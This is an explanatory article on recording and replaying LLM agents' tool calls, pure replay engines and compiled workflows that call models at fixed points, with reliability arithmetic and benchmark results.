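# Record and replay for LLM agents: reusing recorded actions to constrain what a model does

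## What it means to record and replay an agent's actions

Record and replay for LLM agents means storing the actions an agent took on one task and reusing them on a similar task. An LLM agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next. Ordinarily, the model decides every step while the task is running. Any of those decisions can produce a hallucinated action, one with no basis in the task or the environment, such as sending an email to a made-up address. Reusing recorded actions can replace some or all of those decisions, leaving the model fewer chances to go wrong.

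### The loop and the trace

An agent acts through tools, which are pieces of software that can do things like search an inbox or change a calendar. Each action is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, the values the tool needs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the standard loop. The model receives its instructions and the user's request, and replies with one or more tool calls. Ordinary software runs the calls and passes the results back. The model then either calls more tools or writes a final answer. Because each result becomes part of the input to the next decision, a small difference early in a run can change everything after it.

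Suppose a user asks an agent to find Priya's email about the budget review, book the meeting she wants and confirm it with her. The trace, the ordered log of the run, might look like this (the example is invented, with tools of the kind in Yagubyan's experiment):

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_emails | query: "budget review" | one message from Priya Nair, asking for an hour on Thursday afternoon |
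| 2 | get_contact | name: Priya Nair | priya@example.com |
| 3 | list_calendar_events | date: Thursday 5 March | lunch 13:00–14:00; phone call 15:30–16:00 |
| 4 | create_calendar_event | title: Budget review; date: 5 March; time: 14:00; duration: 60 minutes; attendee: priya@example.com | event created |
| 5 | send_email | to: priya@example.com; body: "Thursday at 14:00 works for me." | message sent |

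The model inferred the 14:00 in step 4 from the gap between lunch and the phone call in step 3, not from the request. It took the address in steps 4 and 5 from the result of step 2. A log with only the tool names and arguments would preserve the meeting time but not why the model chose it.

Definitions of a trace differ in what they include. Yagubyan's covers the tool names, the arguments and the agent's final reply. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, adds the result of each call. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*, also include the state of the environment at every step. For an agent that works by clicking on screens, they suggest recording the page layout roughly and the buttons and fields the agent touched in detail. But in Khatchadourian's own experiments, the logging program rewrote the records of cases where the agent's decisions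 had changed between runs, and left the tool outputs blank. As a result, nobody could use those records to check whether what the agent had seen supported its conclusions.

### Why the same request can lead to different actions

An agent given the same request twice may produce two different traces. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* that, even from identical starting states, agents may call different tools, contradict themselves or follow a different strategy.

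Part of the cause is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens, where the most likely one has a 64% chance at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. An unlikely draw mostly changes the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which action an agent takes. In the paper's example of a customer-service agent, a few tokens separate looking up an order from escalating the case to a human. In the calendar task, one token might separate 14:00 from 14:30.

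Hosted models can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, traces the variation to the arithmetic of busy servers. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions can change the total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service, can change that order. The differences are usually tiny, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer allow temperature zero and reject any setting except the default. Exact replay is still possible on one's own machine, and *Causal Agent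 Replay* (2026) reports it for a local model that handles one request at a time and uses a fixed seed for its random draws.

The calendar can also change between runs. If a colleague books Thursday at 14:00 before the second run, step 3 returns a different result, and the agent ought to pick another time. Fixing the seed does not prevent this kind of variation, which is correct behavior rather than a fault.

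Agents can vary more in the arguments they pass to tools than in the order in which they call them. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, at temperature 1 and with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the models. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, runs scored 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Combinations of task and model with a consistent tool order succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for those with an inconsistent order. Variation in the arguments had no measurable link to success, but the grading checked key arguments against loose patterns, and a live calendar would tolerate fewer errors.

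Runs that reach the same outcome can also take different actions. Khatchadourian had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 synthetic data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but called its tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates a problem to a human.

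Those experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Evidence from 2026 suggests that stronger models are more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 467 tasks in simulated web services, running each task five times. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share a model solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. For the leading models, that share was only 2 to 4 percentage points below their average success rate on a single run. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 26 points below.

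### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent of one another, and the agent never recovers from one, the chance that the whole run comes out right is

P(all steps right) = pⁿ

With p = 0.98 and n = 20, this gives about 0.67, so an agent that errs on one step in fifty would fail about one twenty-step task in three. It would complete the five-call calendar task correctly about 90% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that at p = 0.99, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. At p = 0.98, that happens at 35 steps. By the same arithmetic, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises.

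Neither assumption holds up well in practice. For one thing, errors seem to make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an older coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that gap. They also cite repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models, in which a call off the usual path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point increase in the chance that the next call would also be off it.

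The formula can also predict far too low a success rate. Wan and colleagues linked 20 subtasks into a chain and multiplied each model's success rates on the separate subtasks, which predicted that 41.4% of runs would pass, but 74.4% did. They attribute part of the gap to grading, because a chain could pass without a check on every intermediate subtask. They think the rest arises because a model that does well on the early parts of a chain tends to do well on the later ones.

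Recovering from errors also makes a large difference. Wang and colleagues use a simple model with made-up rates. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a run with an error fails permanently with probability 0.05. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 0.25 chance at each step of noticing and fixing the error, about six in ten survive.

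So pⁿ is a rough baseline and a poor forecast, but it does show how a recording might help. A replayed step requires no new decision, so it drops out of the exponent if we count only decision errors. If 15 of the 20 steps are replayed, five decisions remain, and the estimated chance of success rises from 0.67 to 0.90. This is the best case, because it assumes that the recorded steps were correct and still suit the task. An error in the recording would recur on every run.

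### Where the idea comes from

Programmers used record and replay long before language models existed. As Feng and colleagues explain, most of what a program does is predictable, and only a few things vary between runs: input from outside, the timing of parallel threads, and replies from the operating system. A record-and-replay debugger, such as rr, logs only those. It then runs the program again and supplies each logged value at the point where it first arrived, so a rare bug, once recorded, appears in every replay. Web developers do something similar with network traffic, which they save in files called cassettes. *Good to Go* (2026) names both this practice and rr as forerunners of its own system for agents.

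Robotic process automation is office software that records a person's clicks and typing, often as they fill in a form, and then repeats them. Browser-testing tools such as Playwright work in much the same way. In programming by demonstration, the user shows the computer one worked example and the program carries out the same procedure on new cases. Feng and colleagues compare one use of their system, in which a person performs a task once and an agent repeats it later, to programming by demonstration.

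### Replaying answers and replaying actions

These ancestors have left the word "replay" with two meanings, and the literature on agents uses both.

In debugging and testing, replay means feeding recorded answers back to an agent's code to reproduce a past run. The command-line tool agrepl sits between an agent and the network and records all traffic between them. During a replay, it supplies the stored responses from a local file and blocks all network access. In *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (2026), its developer, Mudasiru, reports perfect fidelity across 250 replays. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes the same idea, with the model's responses stored in a recording called a cassette.

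*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision that a developer has marked. It can replay the whole run from the record, or run a few chosen steps live with new code and take the rest from the record. In one test case, an agent mistakes a sum of money for a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock when asked to sell about $1,000. When the tool replays the model's recorded order, the old code makes the same sale and the repaired code blocks it. The tool gave the right verdict in all six test cases. But the cases are small, their model calls are simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults and the tests together, so the result is weak evidence of how many faults the method would catch elsewhere.

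In the other meaning, which is closer to office automation, software carries out the recorded actions again in the live world. For the calendar trace, a full debugging replay feeds back the model's recorded choices and the results in the last column, so no invitation goes out. A replay of the actions calls the five tools again with real effect, so Priya gets another invitation and the last column records whatever the tools return this time.

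Only the replay of actions constrains what an agent does. A debugging replay can help a developer find and mend a fault, but when the next request arrives the model decides every step as before, with nothing from the recording between it and the tools. When software replays actions, the recorded call stands in the place of the model's decision, and at that step the model has no opportunity to invent another. (Khatchadourian uses the word in yet another way, for running an agent afresh under stated conditions and comparing the traces. That measures the variation without reducing it.)

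Developers of agents differ on how much of a task a recording should determine. Some would replay the recorded actions without a model, as *Good to Go* proposes for tasks that recur on a schedule. Some would turn traces into a compiled workflow, a program that runs on an ordinary software engine and calls a model only at fixed points. Others, among them Feng and colleagues in their AgentRR proposal, would let a summary of past runs guide the model while separate checks limit what it may do. Others would have the model decide every step afresh on every run.

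## Replaying the recorded steps with no model

In pure replay, software follows the whole recording and leaves no decisions to a model. The main argument for this approach is that a model cannot invent steps during the run. Any errors must come from the recording, the software or the outside world.

The argument is most persuasive when the model has almost nothing to decide. OpenClaw, a program that runs a personal agent, wakes its model every 30 minutes by default to see whether anything needs attention. Notebookcheck describes a user whose copy made about 25 of these checks overnight. Each check sent 120,000 tokens to Claude Opus and cost about $0.75, for a total of $18.75, mainly to find out whether it was daytime yet, which a clock could have shown. According to OpenClaw's documentation, users can partly avoid this by giving each check its own interval, because the program skips the model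 call when no check is due.

Pure replay also lets a person review the list of calls before the run starts and object to any step. When the model reasons afresh, a reviewer can't see a step until the model has chosen it.

### How the LOOP Skill Engine makes a recording

The LOOP Skill Engine, which appeared in May 2026 as part of the open-source agent framework buddyMe, applies this idea to tasks that recur on a schedule. Its developers consider intervals from five minutes to a day. On the first run, the agent reasons as usual while the engine intercepts its tool calls and saves them in order. Software then turns this trace into a recording called a Loop Skill, which is a list of steps with no branches, in which some arguments are parameters. On later runs the engine fills in the parameters and makes the calls itself.

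The engine validates a recording before relying on it. Replaying a list of recorded steps works only if every argument is the same on each run or software can compute it from the clock or an earlier result. The order of the steps also must not depend on those results. A recording can meet these conditions even if the original run did the wrong thing, so some other systems also check the run's outcome when they store the recording.

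Template extraction decides which parts of the recorded text become parameters. One example is a task that reports the weather in Beijing every morning. In the version below, which uses invented details, the first run is on 12 May 2026, and step 1 returns the conditions "sunny" and the temperature "26".

| Step | Recorded call | Call stored for replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_weather: city "Beijing", date "2026-05-12" | get_weather: city "Beijing", date "{today}" |
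| 2 | write_file: name "weather-2026-05-12.txt", text "sunny, 26°C" | write_file: name "weather-{today}.txt", text "{conditions}, {temperature}°C" |
| 3 | send_message: to "Family", text "Beijing today: sunny, 26°C. A good day for a picnic." | send_message: to "Family", text "Beijing today: {conditions}, {temperature}°C. A good day for a picnic." |

The engine turns values into parameters if they depend on the time, like the date, or come from an earlier result, like the temperature. Its greedy algorithm replaces the longest match first because short values can appear inside long ones. Here the temperature, 26, is also the last two digits of the year. If the algorithm replaced the temperature first, the date would become "20{temperature}-05-12", and after a 19-degree reading the engine would put 2019 in its file names.

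It does not remove every such risk, because two unrelated values can look the same. If the message had gone to a group called "Building 26", text matching alone could have mistaken the building number for the temperature, and a replay on a 14-degree day would then have sent the report to Building 14.

The opposite mistake is to keep something fixed that should change. The words "A good day for a picnic" don't appear in any clock reading or tool result. The model wrote them because it judged 26 degrees and sunshine to be good picnic weather, and the recording keeps the words without that judgment. Eight days later, even with every call succeeding, the engine might send the family "Beijing today: heavy rain, 14°C. A good day for a picnic."

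### What the proofs and measurements cover

The developers prove two theorems about the engine. The first, Replay Determinism, states that a validated recording goes through the same sequence of steps on every future run. This follows almost directly from the design, since the engine runs through a list with no branches and calls no model. The theorem guarantees the number and order of the steps but not that they are the right ones, so the rainy-day picnic message still satisfies it.

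The second theorem, Write Safety, concerns the engine's stored settings. Locks make programs take turns writing to a settings file, and the engine replaces the whole file at once with each new version, so two writers cannot leave it half changed. This protects a recording from corruption, but replaying an intact recording can still send a message to the wrong person.

Over 100 replays, the engine produced identical tool sequences, which confirms that the code does what the first theorem describes. Replay took 0.90 seconds and the agent took 7.82, so replay was about 8.7 times faster. The developers also claim a 99% success rate but report no experiment that measures it. Measuring it would require checking whether many replays gave the user what they wanted, over days when the weather changed and the service sometimes failed.

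The saving in tokens is also a calculation. The developers put it at between 93.3% and 99.98% a month, depending on how often the task runs. Their table assumes that fresh reasoning uses 500 tokens per run, so a daily task uses 15,000 tokens in a 30-day month and a task that runs every five minutes uses 4.32 million. Both percentages are consistent with the recorded version using a flat 1,000 tokens a month.

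Five hundred tokens is very little for an agent, so LOOP's developers have probably understated how many tokens replay saves. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 90,021 input tokens per run for an agent doing everyday tasks, although the provider could serve 88% of them from a cache at a lower price. OpenClaw's documentation gives about 100,000 tokens for a scheduled check that carries the whole conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 for one that starts without it. At 5,000 tokens a run, a task that runs every five minutes would use about 43 million tokens a month.

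Their account of failures is less convincing. They promise that tasks never stall, because the engine has several layers of fallback, the last of which returns the task to the model. But in the procedure they give, the engine only retries a failed step at the next scheduled time. That is sensible if a weather service was briefly down, but if the service has permanently changed its interface, the daily report will keep failing because no model is called to work out what changed.

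### Better-tested programs that call no model

García-Carrasco and colleagues report the success measurements that LOOP lacks. They worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where a grader inspects the database after each run. One family of tasks asks the agent to remove songs from a user's library and playlists by release date, such as all those from before 2021. An agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 of these tasks, and a second agent turned the traces into a compiled workflow. The workflow uses fixed text patterns to extract the year and the comparison ("before", "in or after") from the request. Without calling a model, it then lists the songs, removes the ones that match and verifies the removal.

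The program solved all ten of the new cases, as did the original agent. The program took 0.6 seconds on a typical case, while the agent took 62 seconds and called its model about 13 times. Collecting and compiling the traces cost $0.126, which the savings cover after 31 runs. Ten cases is a small sample, and the authors note that a true success rate as low as 74% could produce the same score. The new cases had new users and music libraries, but every form of the request had already appeared in the traces.

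Their results also show how little an agent can learn from a single trace. When the compiling agent had only one trace, its program solved two of ten cases in the song task and four in a similar task with phone alarms. The compiler treated details of that one example (its comparison, or its alarm and direction) as part of the procedure. LOOP also works from one trace, and its text matching is cruder than an agent that can write and test code. But its tasks are easier in one respect. The request for the Beijing weather never changes, so only the time and the results can differ.

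Programs compiled from three traces scored ten out of ten on both families, but the one for songs still called a model to read the year and the comparison. Even with all 17 traces, whether the program needed a model was partly a matter of chance. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same traces twice more, and both new programs also solved every case but called a model to interpret the comparison.

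A program can also run without a model when there is no earlier run to replay. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) has a model read a simplified copy of a web page once and write the whole sequence of browser actions in advance. The argument for doing this is that it costs less. An ordinary agent would need 2,500 model calls to collect data from 500 profiles in five steps each. At 20,000 tokens a call, Chundru estimates that these calls would cost $150, or $15 if caching cuts the cost by 90%. Writing the sequence once costs less than ten cents.

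The model wrote a usable sequence in 46 of 50 attempts at extracting business listings, 47 of 50 at identifying the technology behind a website and 8 of 10 at filling in complicated forms. Chundru gives the accuracy of the usable sequences as 98%, 96% and 95% respectively. (The 95% cannot be a share of eight sequences, so it must count something smaller, perhaps repeated runs.) For the business listings, this means roughly one attempt in ten failed to give correct data. The few sequences that run normally but collect the wrong data are worrying because the software would repeat the error on all 500 profiles. Chundru therefore has a person read each sequence, and correct it if necessary, before it runs.

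### Errors that repeat across runs

Suppose that an agent has a probability p of getting a whole run right, and that the task comes up N times. Under fresh reasoning, if the runs are independent of one another,

P(all N runs right) = pᴺ

Now suppose that software records the first run and replays it for the other N − 1 without anyone checking it. If the task and the world stay the same, every run has the same outcome as the first, so all N are right with probability p and all N are wrong with probability 1 − p. For p = 0.95 and N = 20, the two approaches compare as follows:

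| | Fresh reasoning | Unchecked recording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 runs are right | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Expected number of wrong runs | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 0.97 | 4.36 |
| Chance that all 20 runs are wrong | about 10⁻²⁶ | 0.05 |

The expected number of wrong runs is N(1 − p) in both columns. Replay leaves the average error rate unchanged, but it replaces errors spread over many users or days with a small chance that every run fails. A developer who tries both systems on one task will probably see no errors from replay and one or two from the agent, and could easily conclude that replay is more accurate.

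*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy does not show this difference, since an agent that always fails on certain tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random. The paper proposes a separate measure of outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over all tasks. Fresh reasoning at p = 0.95 on every task would score 0.81 in the long run. Unchecked replay would score 1, because each recording either always works or never does, and the formula gives 1 in both cases.

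Recent models still vary from run to run when they reason through a task afresh. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two benchmarks, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all of them, so agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs.

Even so, the figure of 0.36 probably understates how reliable fresh reasoning is, since an agent's errors are not independent either. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% were on questions where it took at most two different sequences of actions and was usually wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was 25%. These shares are somewhat too high, because the grading marked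 some correct answers wrong for details such as writing "and" instead of "&".

If the overall error rate is 5%, and 61% of the errors come from tasks the agent always gets wrong while the rest fall at random, the chance of 20 correct runs is about 0.65. If that share is instead 25%, as it is for Llama, the chance is about 0.46. A more consistent model therefore behaves a little more like a recording, so replacing it with replay changes less.

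Whether scattered errors are better than concentrated ones depends on the harm each would do. If a weather report is wrong one day in twenty, the family sometimes gets wet. Twenty monthly payments to the wrong account are much worse than one, especially if nobody checks the account until the end. But a repeated error is easier to recognise as a fault, and correcting the recording prevents all the later ones, whereas noticing an error in fresh reasoning doesn't by itself prevent the next. If the user replaces a wrong recording with a correct one after three runs, the expected number of wrong runs in the series drops from 1 to 0.15.

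Reviewing the recording at the start helps even more, because one review covers every run. If a reviewer rejects nine out of ten wrong recordings and accepts all the correct ones, an accepted recording is wrong with probability of about 0.005, and the expected number of wrong runs in 20 falls to about 0.1. If the model reasoned afresh on each run, the reviewer would have to check all 20 runs to get the same protection.

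Pure replay also keeps an error in one recording from spreading to others, so there is only one list of steps to repair. Errors can spread in systems that give a model its past runs to learn from. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) explains that a faulty run can mislead the model on a new task, and if the system stores the new run too, the error can pass to later tasks. Deleting the original run may then be too late, because *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) observes that the entries derived from it remain in memory.

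### Tasks that suit pure replay

LOOP is restricted to periodic tasks without branches, and its first theorem guarantees the same number of steps on every run. This rules out tasks where the number of steps should change. Removing old songs, for example, takes one call for each song, and the next user will have a different number of them. A plain list of recorded calls would remove as many songs as the first user had. The program from García-Carrasco and colleagues can handle this because its format allows loops, so it can repeat a step until the list runs out.

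The request also has to be specific enough that one recorded run can represent the rest. In Yagubyan's experiments, the similarity of tool order between runs was 0.89 on clearly specified tasks and 0.79 on deliberately vague ones, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings. The similarity of arguments fell from 0.72 to 0.52. There are several reasonable ways to prepare for a meeting, and a replay would repeat whichever one the model chose in the recorded run. An unchecked recording might also be wrong, since those older models completed only 77.1% of runs correctly across all the tasks.

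The best candidates are therefore routine jobs that move data without interpreting it, such as copying yesterday's sales figures into a dated file or posting a server's status to a channel every hour. Booking a meeting with Priya is a poor candidate, even if she asks for the same meeting every week. A parameter can pass her address from one call to the next, but none of the results contains the meeting time. Without a model, someone would have to write code that searches the calendar for a free hour next week.

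## Turning recorded runs into programs that call the model at fixed points

Most of the work in booking Priya's meeting needs no judgment. Code can look up her address, list the day's appointments, find a free hour and send the invitation, in the same order every week. A model is useful for reading "an hour on Thursday afternoon" in her email and for wording the reply. A compiled workflow divides the task this way and calls the model only for narrow questions, such as which day the email proposes. The model's answer may still be wrong, but the model cannot skip the calendar check.

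### The argument for putting code in charge

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for this division. Looping, branching and running steps in sequence are correct only if they happen exactly as specified. Summarising a text has no single correct output, and language models are good at such tasks because they can produce something useful from input they have never met. But a model draws its choice of the next step at random, like the rest of its output, so an agent that controls a loop runs a small risk of choosing the wrong step on every turn.

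Their example is a task that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and writes a report. An agent might fetch the first page twice, leave out the fifth or start the report too early. A three-line loop in ordinary code goes through the whole list and calls the model only to write the summaries, so every page gets a summary, though some may be poor.

A better model makes such mistakes less often, but it can still make them. If it makes the right choice 99.9% of the time, and the task involves 17 choices (eight fetches, eight summaries and the report), the pⁿ formula still predicts a mistake in about one run in sixty. Retries don't guarantee a correct run, because the model also decides whether to retry and when to stop. Software that forces the model's output into a valid format doesn't guarantee one either, because a well-formed instruction can still name the wrong step. Qi and colleagues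 add that when an agent has a long list of rules, the first ones it forgets tend to be those about order, such as running a code checker before saving changes. Following those rules requires keeping track of the task's progress.

This approach assumes that someone knows the right steps in advance. If one of the eight pages is a stub that links to the real article, the loop will summarise the stub, whereas an agent may follow the link. Qi and colleagues accept that an agent may be better for exploratory work, and limit their claim to tasks with a known structure.

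Qi and colleagues also tested their own agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. Code ran the agent's main loop and called Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the judgments. In at most 15 steps, the agent solved 93.5% of the Chrome browser tasks, 80.0% of those that span several apps and all of the operating system tasks. The same model running its own loop, with up to 100 steps, scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7%. Some of the gap may exist because they built their agent for these three groups of tasks. Their headline comparison, 86.8% overall against 80.4% for the best rival, is less informative because no single weighting of the three groups produces both figures, so the two scores must cover different mixes of tasks.

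### Whether agents correct their own slips

Agents can notice and fix some of their own errors, so a wrong choice does not always ruin the run. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made on desktop and web tasks. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. They fixed 54.8% of the errors on desktop tasks but only 32.8% on web tasks. Newer models may fix more of their errors. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%. However, fixing only some errors was not enough. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they fixed every error, 18.0% where they fixed only some and 20.6% where they fixed none.

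*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 2,518 long runs in programming, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. (Solving the task is a stricter standard of recovery than that of Duan and colleagues, who require only that the agent fix the particular error.) Recovery depended heavily on the feedback an agent received. Programming agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed what they had missed. Agents working in a computer terminal more often noticed that something was wrong but did not recover.

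Agents may also ignore evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. The result still suggests that a check written into the program has an advantage because it runs every time, although it catches only the problems its author foresaw.

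*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of having models translate programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use. Both versions used the same models, prompts and tools, and differed only in what controlled the steps. In one, code fixed the order of editing, checking and testing, while in the other the model chose its next step and decided when to stop.

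With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the translations gave the right output on 96.6% of test inputs under the fixed order and 96.4% under the model's control. But translations passed every test in 91.8% of runs under the model's control, against 90.2% under the fixed order. The pattern was the same with the other two models. In the worst runs, the fixed order did better by about a percentage point at most. Its clear advantage was cost, since it used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For one group of programs, a successful translation cost about $40 under the fixed order and over $140 under the model's control. The fixed order's gain in reliability was small and depended on the measure, even though translation with a test suite should favour a fixed order because it has obvious stages and a clear standard of success.

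### Deciding where the model calls go

Lwin and Kumar's pipeline was written by hand, and most agent users will not write one. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent guidelines for turning a completed run into a compiled workflow. The coding agent turns actions into code and values specific to that run into parameters. Where the run involved judgment, the program makes a typed model call, which must return a value of a declared type, such as yes or no. The program selects what the model sees, checks the answer's type and determines what happens next.

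Their example is an analyst who keeps a workbook of rental listings, with one sheet per city. Every Monday the analyst asks an agent to "update LA rentals and flag scams". The agent finds the right sheet, merges in the new listings, flags any that ask for money before the first visit and summarises the changes. The compiled version may need a model in three places:

- In the input layer, a model call turns loose wording into a definite value. Here it works out that "LA" means the sheet for Los Angeles.
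- In the computation layer, a call makes a judgment that is hard to write as a rule, such as whether a listing is a scam.
- In the output layer, a call puts the results into words. Code has already worked out which prices changed, and the model writes the message about them.

FlashScript then removes as many of these calls as it can. One way is to cache answers behind a guard, a condition that must hold before the program reuses an answer. For example, the program stores from the recorded run that "LA" means Los Angeles, and reuses that answer if the name the analyst types is in its table. If the name isn't there, the program calls the model to choose among the existing sheets. Another way is to codify a judgment by replacing it with a rule. The third is to combine independent questions into one call, which could cover all the new listings together.

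Codifying saves the most, because the program never calls the model for that question again, but it is also the riskiest. The paper's sample rule for scams looks for "send" or "pay", then "Venmo" or "Zelle" (two American payment services), then "before", in that order. It would miss "Before the viewing, send $200 by Zelle", because "before" comes first. It would also flag an honest landlord who writes "Never pay anyone by Venmo before a visit". A model would probably get both right. The rule would repeat these mistakes every week, because it gives the same answer every time.

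In a small trial of this example, an agent with written instructions averaged 38 seconds and 42,000 tokens, and it named new columns and marked removed listings inconsistently over three runs. The program flagged the same listings as the agent, produced identical sheets each time, and took 6.7 seconds and used 6,700 tokens.

### The WorkBench test

The main test used WorkBench, a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board. A grader compares the final state of the databases with the correct one. Sabouri and colleagues chose the 120 tasks about website statistics, which come from 12 templates with ten versions each. A typical task is to plot the number of engaged users if it has fallen by more than 10% since a given date.

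Claude Haiku 4.5 first did every task three times without help, at temperature 1. For each template, the grader picked the best run. A coding agent using the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 then turned that run into both a skill (written instructions for an agent) and a program. Haiku did each task three more times with the skill, and it also answered the model calls when the programs ran.

| | Agent | Agent with skill | Compiled program |
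|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Tasks correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| Repeat runs with the same tool calls as the first | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
| Time per run | 4.3 s | 4.4 s | 1.5 s |

The skill helped, but the agent still had to carry out the instructions, and it sometimes added up a column of daily visits wrongly, a kind of mistake that code doesn't make. The programs solved all 108 tasks that weren't used to write them, which were nine of the ten versions of each template. The agent solved 96% of these tasks with the skill and 90% without it.

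The gap widened when Sabouri and colleagues combined up to ten requests into one. The programs were still correct every time, while the accuracy of the agent with skills fell to about 23%. The agent had the skills for all the requests at once and seemed to mix them up, adding unrequested plots and leaving out requested ones. With ten requests, it reproduced the outcome of its first run only 10% of the time.

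One of the skills lowered the agent's accuracy on a template from 0.87 to 0.67. The template asks for a comparison of percentage growth, but the run that the grader had picked compared totals. Both methods gave the same answer on that version of the task, so the grader accepted the run, and the shortcut went into the skill. The program did not have this error because the coding agent was instructed to plan before writing it, and the plan exposed the shortcut.

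The coding agent also had the template, with the changeable parts marked, when it wrote each program, whereas Sabouri and colleagues describe the skill as written from the run alone. Better information may therefore explain some of the programs' advantage, and a further experiment supports this. Programs written only from a run worked on the original task but failed on unseen versions of it. Programs written only from the template generalised well and averaged 1.8 model calls per run. Adding the recorded run cut this to 1.5, because the coding agent could write guards that accepted more inputs. So the template and the planning instructions made the programs correct, while the recording reduced model calls and gave reviewers past decisions to inspect.

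Haiku was a weak baseline. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that it scored 74.8% across all 690 WorkBench tasks, compared with 97.7% for Claude Fable 5, the best model tested. A stronger agent would probably close much of the accuracy gap, but not the gap in tokens. It might still make some such errors, since Styles and Miller saw Claude Opus 4.8 compare a percentage with a raw value on a similar task.

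The test also left out the hardest part of the rental example, deciding whether a listing is suspicious. The 12 programs contained 69 model calls in total, 49 to interpret the request and 20 to word the reply. None were in the computation layer, because the coding agent had turned every judgment about the data into a rule. That is possible when the question is whether a number has crossed a threshold, but judging whether a listing is suspicious is harder to codify. Sabouri and colleagues plan a separate benchmark for judgments of that kind.

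### Workflows with typed steps

Many users will have only a record of what their agent did, without a template. García-Carrasco and colleagues work from traces alone, using several per task so that their compiling agent can identify what varies between them. One result is the song-removal program described earlier, which needed no model. Their workflows are graphs in which each node performs one step and belongs to one of three types.

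| Node | What it does | What it can return | What can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | runs code or calls a tool | whatever the operation returns | the state of the app |
| DECIDE | asks a model one bounded question | a label from a declared set, a score or a probability | the declared set or scale |
| GENERATE | asks a model for an open-ended value | anything in the declared format | the format only |

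A simplified workflow for the request "Move my wake-up phone alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest" starts with an EXECUTE node that lists the user's alarms. A DECIDE node then has a model choose which alarm the user means from that list plus "none of these". If the answer is "none of these", a GENERATE node has a model write an explanation and the run ends. Otherwise, another DECIDE node has a model choose whether the alarm should move earlier or later, and EXECUTE nodes change its time and disable the others. No path calls a model more than twice, which a reviewer can confirm before the workflow runs.

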